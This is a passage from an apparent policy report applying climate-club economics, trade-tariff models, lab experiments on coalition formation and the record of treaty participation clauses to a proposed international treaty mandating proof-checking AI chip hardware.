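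These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the rival government might not believe that the government was unaware. Hardware that blocked unproven programs would help because it would restrain companies as well as states. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, makes AI labs the players instead. In that model, a voluntary intermediary arranges cooperation between labs and spends its fees on safety research. The model leaves out rivalry between states.

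Governments have options other than racing or pausing, including sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse in Root's model, but it can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. Root does find, though, that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. The possibility of sabotage makes it riskier to let a rival hold a signing key for chip updates.

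None of the models uses measured values for its most important quantities. Engineers could measure some of these before a treaty exists, by testing how quickly prototype hardware detects a forbidden program, what the monitoring costs, and how long it takes to release locked chips after a breach. The value a government places on winning is much harder to establish, and a negotiating government has reasons to misstate it.

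## Estimates and simulations of leakage and trade clubs

The examples so far used invented figures for a holdout's gains and the penalty needed to make it join. Economists have estimated both for climate policy, using trade data and models of the world economy.

### How much business moves abroad

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere when a group of countries cuts its own. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) describes two main ways it happens. Firms that pay for carbon lose customers to foreign firms that don't. Countries with a carbon price also burn less fossil fuel, which lowers world fuel prices and encourages other countries to burn more. A hardware mandate could affect prices similarly, because ordinary chips would become cheaper for outsiders if members stopped buying them.

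Economists usually forecast leakage by modeling world trade with a carbon price in some countries. Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 310 such estimates from 25 studies. They typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, meaning that emissions elsewhere rose by about 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes cut in countries with a carbon price. With a carbon charge on imports, the mean fell to 6%.

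Studies of what happened afterwards give a more mixed picture. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined European manufacturing under the EU's emissions trading system and found no evidence of leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) did find an effect from the Kyoto Protocol. Countries with binding targets increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%. (This is a change in imports, so it isn't comparable with the 14%.)

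Real policies were milder than the modelled ones, which probably explains part of the difference. European carbon prices were low for years, and governments gave free permits to the industries most likely to move. Factories also take a long time to relocate, while most models show the economy after it has fully adjusted. Studies that compare one industry or country with another can't easily detect leakage through world fuel prices, which affect all of them. A hardware mandate could look harmless in its first years for the same reasons, especially if governments exempted the most exposed firms.

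AI computing could also move more easily than steelmaking, because customers can rent it over the internet. Company profits may be a closer comparison, since firms can move them on paper without moving their factories. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) compared foreign-owned firms in tax havens with local firms there. The foreign-owned firms were far more profitable, and the economists treated most of the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere. They estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Data centres still need land, electricity and chips, so AI computing is probably less mobile than profits but more mobile than steelmaking.

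### What a country gains by staying out

A holdout gains business from abroad and also avoids the cost of the policy. Trade models can estimate the two gains together. Hagen and Schneider built such a model with 15 regions. If global climate damage is $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide and nobody uses tariffs, China in it would save almost $20 billion a year by leaving an agreement that included everyone. The United States and Japan would gain slightly by leaving. The European Union would rather stay, because in this model its firms can pass much of the cost of carbon on to foreign customers.

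*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) gives larger figures for a higher carbon tax. If every other country charges $131 a tonne, dropping the tax brings a gain equivalent to 1.5% of consumption for a country in Europe, and close to 4% for Russia or a country in the Middle East. The gain is largest for countries that produce oil and gas or depend heavily on them. Under a hardware mandate, the comparable case would be a state whose economy relied on uncertified computing.

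### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) asked in *Climate Clubs* how large a tariff would outweigh such gains. Club members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. The tariff covers even low-carbon goods because its purpose is to make countries join. A charge on the carbon in imports would miss too many emissions. For example, American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

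The model divides the world into 15 regions and uses data for 2011. Without a club, each region sets a carbon price that reflects only its own share of the damage. A country with a tenth of the world economy would charge $2.50 a tonne when the global damage is $25 a tonne. Nordhaus tried 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100), each equal to the global damage assumed for a tonne of emissions, with 11 tariffs from zero to 10%. For each version, he searched by computer for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change.

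An example for the United States shows how the tariff works. In the example, all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| United States | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit from less warming | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Inside, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
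| Outside, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Inside, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

Without a tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining, but with a 4% tariff it gains $44.1 billion. Most of this change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by taxing the remaining outsiders. Without that gain, joining would still be better than facing the tariff, but by only $7.4 billion. By a rough calculation, a 2% tariff would then no longer be enough to make joining worthwhile.

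These gains from taxing outsiders largely remove the tipping point. In the earlier ten-state example, penalties brought members no income, so they had little effect until most states had joined. In Nordhaus's model, tariffs benefit a member most when few others have joined and hurt an outsider most when nearly all have. The incentive to join is therefore about as strong at the start as at the end. At a 2% tariff, summed across regions, the gain from being the only member is $98 billion a year and the loss from being the only outsider is $102 billion.

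With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with the original Kyoto members and no tariffs, the coalition also collapsed every time. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a tariff of about 5% secured nearly all of them. But at $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, and with medium tariffs so few regions joined that the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 club.

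Higher carbon prices are harder to sustain because the cost of joining rises faster than the price. In this model, costs rise with the square of the emissions cut, so joining at $100 costs a region roughly 16 times as much as joining at $25, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results changed considerably, especially at the two higher prices. Varying the tariff assumptions by a factor of six made almost no difference.

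Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff and the European Union in 83%, compared with 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Regions that trade a lot and use little carbon tend to join. But every region preferred a modest club to no club, which suggests that even reluctant states might accept a treaty if the standard were low enough.

### When outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider used Nordhaus's 15 regions and four levels of climate damage but modelled trade in more detail. Unlike Nordhaus, they let outsiders respond with an equal tariff. They also let the carbon price rise as more regions joined, because each member took into account the damage its emissions did to the others. They checked all 32,767 possible coalitions to see whether any member would leave or any outsider would join.

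Without tariffs, they found a stable coalition with 58% of the world economy when damage was $12.50 a tonne, and one with 32% when it was $50. These coalitions cut global emissions by only about 1%, though they look large next to the three-member limit in the theory. One-sided tariffs worked much as they did for Nordhaus. A 1% tariff brought in every region when damage was $12.50 a tonne, but at $100 it took a 10% tariff.

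With retaliation, large tariffs could still sustain a full or nearly full coalition, but having no coalition was also stable. At $25 and a 2% tariff, starting a club alone would cost the United States about $10 billion a year and China about $30 billion, whereas Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion as the only member. At $50 or $100, with a 1% tariff and retaliation, there was no stable coalition of any size.

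The smallest coalition that could survive retaliation made up well over half of the world economy. In most cases, this was larger than the coalition that had formed without tariffs, so a club that introduced tariffs at that point would have fallen apart. The exceptions were at $12.50, and at $25 with tariffs above 7%. This supports the earlier suggestion that a hardware treaty should delay its penalties until most of the relevant states have joined.

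Retaliation can help a club that is already large. In Bourany's model, if outsiders retaliate at a tenth of the club's tariff rate, the best achievable carbon tax falls slightly. But if they fully match the club's tariffs, a large club can threaten a trade war that hurts the outsiders more, and a 100% tariff brings every country into the club at the globally best carbon tax. A government would need to be very confident in the model before threatening such a tariff.

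### Border charges and clubs compared

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, *Econometrica*, 2025) compares two uses of trade policy. In the first, governments tax the carbon in their imports to reduce emissions abroad. In the second, they form a club like Nordhaus's and use border taxes to punish countries that stay out. The model has many countries and industries and follows carbon through global supply chains. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour derived formulas for the best possible taxes, so the results show the most that each approach could achieve.

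Border taxes on carbon delivered 3.4% of what globally optimal carbon pricing would achieve, while the club delivered 33–68%. Iverson attributes the 68% to a club with the United States, the European Union and China as committed core members. By these estimates, penalties that deter free riders achieve 10 to 20 times as much as charges that neutralise leakage, so Barrett's distinction between the two matters in practice.

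Iverson points out that the formulas apply only to clubs that every country ends up joining. The model also treats the core members as committed from the start, so it doesn't explain why they would form the club.

### Asking less of outsiders

Iverson's own proposal is meant for a world where only a few countries are willing to lead. These countries form a first tier and choose their own carbon price. Everyone else must charge a set fraction of that price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. This gives leaders more reason to act, because each dollar they add to their carbon price also raises everyone else's. Iverson compares this to a donor who matches other people's gifts to charity.

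The model covers the 11 largest economies and the rest of the world, with data for 2019 and global damage of $120 a tonne. It has three stable first tiers, made up of the European Union and either the United States, Britain or Australia. The pair with the United States does far more than the others. It sets a carbon price of about $72, which is 60% of the efficient level, and requires others to charge 42% of that, or about $30.

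| Arrangement | Share of the efficient cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Every country acts alone | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and EU | 9% |
| Two tiers, US and EU don't coordinate their own prices | 16% |
| Two tiers, US and EU cooperate fully | about 33% |

Much of the improvement comes from cheap emissions cuts in other countries. If the United States and the European Union, with 22% of world emissions, made all the cuts themselves, a given global reduction would cost about 11 times the minimum. If all other countries charged a tenth of the US and EU emissions price, it would cost 2.5 times the minimum.

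The tariffs needed to make other countries comply are fairly small. They are well below 1% for Britain and Canada, which trade heavily with the leaders, and about 5% for Australia and Brazil. The United States, itself one of the leaders, is the hardest country to hold to the agreement. The European Union would have to threaten it with a tariff of more than 7% to get full cooperation, or just under 4% if Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia joined in. Iverson cites earlier work by Böhringer and Rutherford suggesting that the United States may be "too big to punish".

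China does best by staying in the second tier, where it gains almost $70 billion a year compared with acting alone. It would lose about $10 billion by moving up. The match rate would then rise to 59%, but the leaders' carbon price would fall from 60% to 51% of the efficient level, because fewer emissions would be left outside for them to influence.

Iverson largely assumes that there will be no trade war. The model sets the match rate equal to the leaders' share of the world economy, on the theory that this is the most they could demand without provoking retaliation. Iverson calls this rule ad hoc. The results also depend on how economies are measured. In an earlier calibration, which used market exchange rates instead of adjusting for local prices, the United States, the European Union and Britain achieved more than half of the efficient cut. A blog post, *Tiered climate clubs*, argues that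 the idea is not very new, since the EU's carbon border charge already offers foreign producers something similar.

A hardware treaty could copy the two tiers. The leading chip powers might require full proof checks at home and ask other states only to register their chips and report what large data centres run. This would be much easier for other states to accept, and it fits Harstad's argument for having more members and asking less of each.

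### Breadth against depth

Nordhaus fixed the carbon price and the tariff, then counted which countries joined. Bourany solves for the price, the tariff and the members together to maximize world welfare. A higher carbon price cuts emissions more in each member country but drives some members away.

If no country could leave, the best tax would be $131 a tonne. Because countries can leave, the best club charges $114 and puts a 48% tariff on outsiders' goods. It includes nearly every country, but not Russia, some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria or Iran. This club secures about 90% of the gains from a compulsory $131 tax. Bringing in Russia would mean cutting the tax to around $50, which would lose far more than Russia's membership would add.

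No tariff is large enough to bring in every country at the higher tax. Bourany calculated what each country would lose if all the others imposed a 500% tariff, which would almost end its exports. Europe and the trading economies of Asia would lose more than 5% of their consumption. Russia and the Middle East would lose less, and they would gain the most from dropping the carbon tax. Nordhaus's simpler formula for tariff losses has no such limit.

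Bourany's figures have changed from version to version.

| Version | Best tax if nobody could leave | Best tax for the club | Tariff | Main countries left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourany (2024) | $150 | $100 | 50% | Russia |
| March 2025 | about $130 | about $110 | about 50% | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran |
| Abstract for Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* | $200 | $120 | 90% | Russia, Gulf countries, Nigeria |

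In each version, lowering the standard to attract more members is worthwhile, and Russia still stays out. The size of the tariff is much less certain. The tariffs in all three versions are many times higher than Nordhaus's, partly because the carbon taxes are higher. When Bourany limits the tariff to less than 5%, no carbon tax above $30 attracts a large enough club. This is closer to Nordhaus's result at $25.

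The kind of tariff also matters. If the club taxed only the carbon emitted in making outsiders' goods, it would have to charge $1,250 a tonne to have the same effect as the 50% tariff, because most goods involve little carbon relative to their price. If trade rules required members to charge foreigners the same carbon price as their own firms, the best achievable carbon price would fall to $45 a tonne, and many countries would stay out. A tariff of roughly 30–40% on outsiders' oil and gas would bring in even Russia and Saudi Arabia, because it would cut their main source of income.

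### From carbon to chips

None of these models includes AI chips. Economists could build one for a hardware mandate, but they would need to know how much certification costs, how much business would move to outsiders, and how easily buyers could replace one supplier's chips with another's. Until then, the climate results can only suggest which of these factors matter most.

The cost of certification corresponds to the carbon price in Nordhaus's climate club. Suppose a country spends $200 billion a year on AI computing. If proof checks add 5%, a mandate costs it $10 billion a year. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion, which is more than the mandate. If proof checks add 20%, the mandate costs $40 billion, and the tariff would have to be around 10%, the level at which Nordhaus thought tariffs would begin to seriously burden world trade. (The tariff figures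 are for 2011, and the same tariffs would do more harm in today's larger economy.) If members had to give up neural networks because nobody could prove them safe, the cost would be far higher, and the club would probably fail, as Nordhaus's does at a carbon price of $100 a tonne. Cheaper proof-writing tools might therefore increase membership more than harsher penalties would.

A penalty that applied only to uncertified chips and AI services would resemble the border taxes on carbon, which achieved very little, because such services are a small part of most countries' exports. But closing members' markets to a country that relied on renting out uncertified computing for its income would work more like Bourany's tariff on oil and gas.

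General tariffs would be stronger but hard to justify for AI hardware. Nordhaus wanted trade law explicitly amended so that governments would treat climate change as a special case and not use tariffs for every worthy cause. He also warned that the danger to the trading system would outweigh the club's benefits unless those benefits were clear. Governments agree much less on the benefits of proof-checking hardware than on those of cutting emissions.

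Trade in advanced chips also depends on a few firms, whereas these models spread trade over whole economies. When buyers have no other supplier, refusing to sell could hurt a holdout far more than a 5% tariff. But a club without the few states where those firms operate would have little to withhold. Tariff models are also a poor guide to how long refusing to sell would remain effective, because they don't allow for a holdout that spends years building its own chip industry.

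A tonne of carbon does the same damage whichever country emits it, so a climate club that achieves a third of the efficient cut has done a third of the job. Bourany's club can therefore leave out Russia and still be useful, but in the weakest-link case a hardware treaty would fail if it left out the United States or China. For the same reason, Iverson's lighter duties for the second tier would be safe only if the states in it had too little computing power to build a dangerous system.

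Those two governments may also be the hardest to persuade with tariffs. The models assume that governments want to maximise national income or consumption, and in Bourany's results the loss that any tariff can cause is limited. A government that valued leadership in AI at more than a few per cent of its citizens' consumption would refuse to join however high the tariff.

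## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and penalties

Most of the models so far assume that states care only about their own payoffs and foresee how the others will respond. Economists test these assumptions on people, usually students, who play similar games for money. The experiments support some of the theory, but they also show that people often reject agreements that would earn them money, because somebody else would get a free ride.

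### How a coalition experiment works

Subjects sit at computers in small groups without knowing who else is in their group. In each round, each subject first decides whether to join an agreement. If it forms, its members must contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group, including those who stayed out. At the end, the experimenters pay subjects cash for the points they earned.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, added a minimum-participation clause that the groups chose themselves. They put 72 people in groups of six for 20 rounds. Each person started every round with 10 points. Anyone who joined the coalition paid all 10, and each member's payment gave everyone in the group 4.5 points on average. If nobody joined, each person kept 10. If all six joined, each got 27, but someone who stayed out while the other five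 joined got 32.5.

Each group first voted on how many members the agreement would need, and the most popular number won. For 60 seconds, members could see one another's intended votes and change their own. They then had 60 seconds to join or refuse, and could see the others' decisions as they came in. If too few joined, nobody paid anything.

In half the groups, every contribution was worth having, so the best outcome was for all six to join. In the other half, contributions beyond the third produced nothing, so it was best for three to join and three to free-ride. Theory predicts that people who care only about money will choose the efficient clause in both cases, and that the agreement will then form.

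| | Best with six members | Best with three members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the efficient clause | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 72% | 49% |
| Agreements formed once the group had adopted it | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 85% | 48% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 80% | 32% |

The prediction held up well when everyone was needed. Groups in that version earned 87.5% of the maximum, compared with 22–61% in three earlier experiments without such a clause. The earlier games also differed in other ways, so the clause may not explain the whole gap. Giving some subjects 5 points per contribution and others 4 made no significant difference, though real states are far more unequal.

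### Blocking a profitable agreement

The prediction failed when the efficient agreement left three people outside. Once three had refused, the agreement needed all of the other three, who would each get 13.5 points if they all joined and 10 if it failed. Groups adopted the three-member clause 59 times, and 31 of those agreements failed. In 18 of the failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the clause. This fits the earlier warning that a government's vote for a clause is poor evidence that it intends to join.

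Groups also adopted a six-member clause in 26% of these rounds, although three of the six contributions would be wasted. Each member of a six-person agreement got 13.5 points, the same as in a three-person agreement. The only difference was that the six-person agreement left no one outside to get 23.5 points.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. In a standard model, a person's satisfaction is their own payoff minus a fraction *α* of the average amount by which the others are ahead. A member of a three-person agreement gains 3.5 points but ends up 10 behind each of three free riders, an average of 6 across the five other players. That person will refuse if *α* is above 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

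If inequality aversion causes agreements to fail, they should fail more often when joining costs more, because the cost of joining is also the gap in payoffs between members and free riders. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, varied this gap while keeping the required number of members the same, and agreements formed less often when the gap was wider. Requiring more members did not help, even though it leaves fewer free riders. They suggest that larger agreements may be harder to coordinate.

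### Holding out for the last member

One doubt about the theory of participation clauses is whether nine states would give up a good agreement because a tenth stayed out. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested a small version of that choice with groups of four people, who each received 20 points a round. Anyone could volunteer for an agreement that required its members to contribute all their points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on whether to go ahead, with a single vote against stopping the agreement.

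In one version, each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player. If three players formed an agreement without the fourth, they would get about 23 points each instead of 20, and the fourth would get 44. In the other version, the return was 0.65 points, and three members would get about 38 each. Standard theory predicts an agreement of three players in the first version and two in the second, because those are the smallest agreements that leave their members better off than no agreement.

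The subjects mostly refused to start an agreement unless all four players joined. Three volunteers started one only 23% of the time in the first version and 37% in the second, while four did so 69% and 91% of the time. As a result, 83% of the agreements that formed in the first version included all four players, as did 68% in the second. The groups still contributed more than control groups that could not form an agreement.

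Dislike of inequality can't easily explain all of this. Kosfeld and colleagues calculate that *α* would have to be above 2 for someone to reject a three-person agreement in the second version. Such a person would rather lose two points than see the average lead of the others grow by one. Because the same four people played together for 20 rounds, some of those voting no may instead have been holding out for the fourth player to join, much as states do in Kováč and Schmidt's model. Holding out isn't the whole explanation either, because subjects also blocked profitable agreements in an experiment that reshuffled the groups between rounds.

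### Larger groups

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight or twelve. They adjusted the returns so that an agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable whatever the group's size. The payoffs in the table follow from their formula, on the assumption that a lone outsider contributes nothing.

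| | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements formed | 41% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed agreements that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Volunteers went ahead when one person stayed out | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Outsiders who volunteered after a rejection | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| Member's payoff if one person stays out | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Member's payoff if everyone joins | 23 | 23 | 23 |
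| Average payoff after a failed vote | 15 | 13 | 12 |

In a group of four, holding out was a reasonable gamble. People still contributed a little after a failed vote, so a volunteer who rejected an agreement of three lost only about 2 points that round. If the outsider then joined, which happened nearly half the time, the volunteer could gain 6 points in every later round. In a group of twelve, a volunteer who rejected an agreement of eleven lost about 9 points for a smaller chance of gaining 2 a round, yet somebody rejected such an agreement nearly three times out of four.

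The main reason was that all volunteers had to agree. About a fifth of subjects always voted against an agreement that left a few people out, and this share did not change significantly with group size. But if a fifth of people vote this way, the chance that at least one does rises from 49% among three volunteers to 91% among eleven. In the experiment, 42% of the groups of four had such a person, compared with 90% of the groups of twelve.

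A hardware treaty should therefore not give each signatory a second vote on whether to start. A clause can fix in advance how many states must join, so that a government offended by free riders can stay out without stopping the others. That government could still block the treaty if the required number couldn't be reached without it, as in the experiment with groups of six, so it would help to have a few more willing states than the clause requires.

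Relaxing the participation requirement may not help, however. Gerber and co-authors compared a rule requiring full participation with two weaker rules. One accepted partial participation, and the other allowed a partial agreement only after an attempt at full participation had failed. Neither produced more agreements than the full-participation rule. In theory, the fallback gives participants an incentive to hold out.

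### Asking for less

Harstad's model predicted that an agreement could attract more members by requiring less of each. In an experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, few people joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for them jointly, as the small-coalition models predict. Contrary to Harstad's prediction, lowering the required contribution did not attract more members.

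Letting the members set the requirement worked better. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. Nobody could be required to contribute more than they had proposed, and proposing a high minimum was safe because it took effect only if everyone else proposed at least as much. More people joined under this rule and the groups contributed substantially more, though some people still stayed out. When the experimenters required everyone to take part in setting the minimum, contributions often came close to the best possible level.

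The states in a hardware treaty could use the same procedure to decide how strict the proof checks should be. One reluctant member could then hold the standard down for all of them, which would matter a great deal if a weak standard left the main danger in place. The best results came when everyone had to take part, but no authority can make every state do so.

These findings weaken the case for starting with an easy agreement on chip locations or training runs and expecting wide membership to follow. They don't refute it, because a government may care more about the actual burden than a student in an experiment cares about a few points. But how states arrive at the requirement may matter as much as how light it is.

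### Known and unknown thresholds

In theory, states facing a catastrophe with a known threshold mainly need to coordinate. McEvoy and Stranlund describe two studies from the 1980s in which each member of a seven-person group decided whether to give up $5 for a shared benefit that required a minimum number of contributors. Groups succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three.

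The experiments also tested a promise to refund contributions if the group fell short. A minimum-participation clause gives similar protection to a state that ratifies early. In these studies, the promise had no significant effect on how many people contributed. Presumably some people held back because they hoped others would contribute, and a refund doesn't remove that incentive.

In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups had to contribute a threshold amount to prevent a catastrophe. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always met it, even when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. When groups were unsure of the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Both results matched the theory.

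### Linking cooperation to trade

Barrett and Dannenberg later tested whether people would choose to use trade penalties to enforce cooperation, and whether they could then get past the tipping point. Their experiment used 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five.

The groups first played five rounds of an ordinary free-rider game, in which everyone also received a fixed income representing free trade. They then voted four times on whether to link trade to contributions, and played five rounds after each vote. In the linked game, contributors traded freely with one another but had a trade war with non-contributors, which hurt both sides. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods, and subjects made their choices by handing in a red or black card.

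Trade was worth three times as much in some groups as in others. In the high-value groups, contributing became a player's better choice once three of the other four players contributed, while in the low-value groups it took all four. The earlier formula for a tipping point with retaliation gives 2.5 and 3.5, which round up to the same thresholds of three and four.

The experimenters also tested two rules for linking. Under the first, a single vote made everybody play the linked game, and each person then chose whether to contribute. Under the second, linking needed as many votes as the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. The second rule works like a treaty with a minimum-participation clause.

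| Trade gains and rule | Linked after first vote | Linked after last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last phase | Average payoff of all groups, last phase | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, one vote | 80% | 80% | 94% | 20.9 | 22 |
| Large, treaty | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.5 | 22 |
| Small, one vote | 100% | 75% | 72% | 11.8 | 14 |
| Small, treaty | 40% | 75% | 100% | 13.1 | 14 |

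With large trade gains and the one-vote rule, 19 of the 20 groups tried linking, and 15 of them reached nearly full cooperation. With small gains, all 20 tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Groups that failed to coordinate usually did not recover. In 15 of 18 cases, they either kept failing or went back to the ordinary game.

Groups almost always cooperated once they had adopted the treaty rule, but many were slow to adopt it. When trade gains were small, 12 of the 20 groups declined at the first vote and five never linked. By the standard theory, voting no was a mistake, because a treaty that takes effect only with enough votes is safe to vote for.

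Expectations may explain the reluctance. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the treaty groups who had never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same in both games, while those who had played it expected a difference. Anyone who thinks the others choose at random will prefer the ordinary game because its free-riding payoffs look better. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game whose best outcome was less attractive but easier to sustain. Groups did significantly better in the tipping game, yet many kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma. States might similarly reject a treaty with penalties because a voluntary one appears to offer higher payoffs.

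Commitment mattered more than the number of votes. In a third version of the experiment, linking needed the same majority, but players who voted for it did not have to contribute. This version did no better than letting one player impose the link. For a hardware treaty, a resolution in favour of penalties would therefore be a poor substitute for states binding themselves to the mandate.

The experiment did not test whether members would carry out penalties, which is the greatest doubt about them, because the computer started each trade war automatically. The players were also identical, unlike the members who disagreed over an embargo in Eichner and Pethig's model. And no player gained business from the others' restraint, though a state with uncertified industry would.

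### From students to governments

Subjects in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. In the trade experiment a point was worth four cents, so a group that missed full cooperation by 4 points lost 16 cents a person per round. People can afford to punish a free rider when they lose so little by it. In Kosfeld and colleagues' groups, three volunteers were more willing to go ahead without the fourth player when the agreement was more productive and refusing therefore cost more. A government that thought a hardware mandate would prevent a disaster might also accept some free riders, which would make its threat to wait for them less believable.

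Governments have advisers who can work out a tipping point and months to explain it to one another, so they should make fewer mistakes from misunderstanding the game than the students in these experiments did. But they still face uncertainty about what others will do, and even students who fully understood their own payoffs failed to coordinate.

Experiments are most useful for testing a clause or voting rule that is supposed to work through simple incentives. If it fails among six people who can see every payoff, there is less reason to trust it among states that have to guess the payoffs. Success is weaker evidence, because the computer enforced every promise to contribute. None of these games included a rival whose lead might threaten the other players, so they are of little use in predicting whether the United States and China would accept a mandate.

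Governments also answer to citizens, whose sense of fairness may differ from that of students in a laboratory. Tingley and Tomz studied public opinion on climate change in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for making a country's restraint on fossil fuel use depend on restraint by other countries, but significant support for economic sanctions against polluters, especially those that violated a treaty. If people felt the same way about dangerous AI, a government might find it easier to penalise a holdout than to suspend its own mandate until the holdout joined.

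## The record of environmental, arms and tax agreements

Governments have written participation thresholds, trade bans and member benefits into treaties since at least the 1960s. Unlike the students in the laboratory games, they had a great deal to lose. But it is often hard to tell whether a clause changed anything, because we can't observe what would have happened under the same treaty without it.

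### Thresholds and the states that block them

Each of these treaties has a minimum-participation clause.

| Treaty | What it needs to take effect | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 1992 | 1997 |
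| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | 2015 | 2016 |

The longest delays had less to do with how many states a treaty needed than with whether it needed a particular reluctant one.

Kyoto limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008–12. To take effect, it had to be ratified by enough of them to account for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced 36%, so when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the other countries accounted for only 64%. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which had produced 17%. Japan and Canada had produced 12% between them and could have blocked it together, which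 helps to explain why both won generous credit for their forests.

The original Kyoto bargain already favored Russia. Its limit was its 1990 emissions level, but its economy had since collapsed, and by Barrett's figures its emissions in 2005 were 29% below the limit. It could sell the difference to countries that exceeded their limits. Late in 2001, the other governments almost doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's chances. Russia ratified the treaty that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

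The clause gave Russia a strong bargaining position and eventually secured its signature, but it brought no cut in Russian emissions because the limit was so loose. Barrett concludes that the clause did little to change behaviour. The other members probably would not have waited for Russia indefinitely, either. The EU had passed its own emissions trading law in 2003, and trading began six weeks before Kyoto took effect. A hardware treaty that needed one particular chip-maker might end up with rules that the chip-maker's existing products already met.

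European governments had also tried making their cuts conditional on action by others. In 1992, as Barrett recounts, the European Community offered to tax carbon and energy if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered a 15% emissions cut on similar terms and settled for 8%. So a threat to do nothing unless others act can be credible and still fail if the others don't value the threatened action enough to act in return.

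Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol did not guarantee compliance. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above that level, and in 2012 Canada left. Kyoto's main penalty was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but the country also had to consent to its limit for that period. Barrett points out that the country could insist on a looser limit and so cancel the penalty.

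The Paris Agreement has a similar pair of thresholds, but it took effect in under 11 months. Its duties are light, since each government sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. There was also no state that could have blocked it alone. The emissions threshold was a share of global emissions, and states other than China (20%) and the United States (18%) accounted for 62%.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force throughout. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its text provides otherwise. A participation clause therefore makes a state's decision to join pivotal, but a member that leaves after the treaty has started usually does not end it and can free-ride on the remaining members. A hardware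 treaty could suspend everyone's obligations whenever membership fell below the threshold, but the remaining members would be tempted to ignore that rule.

### A treaty with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

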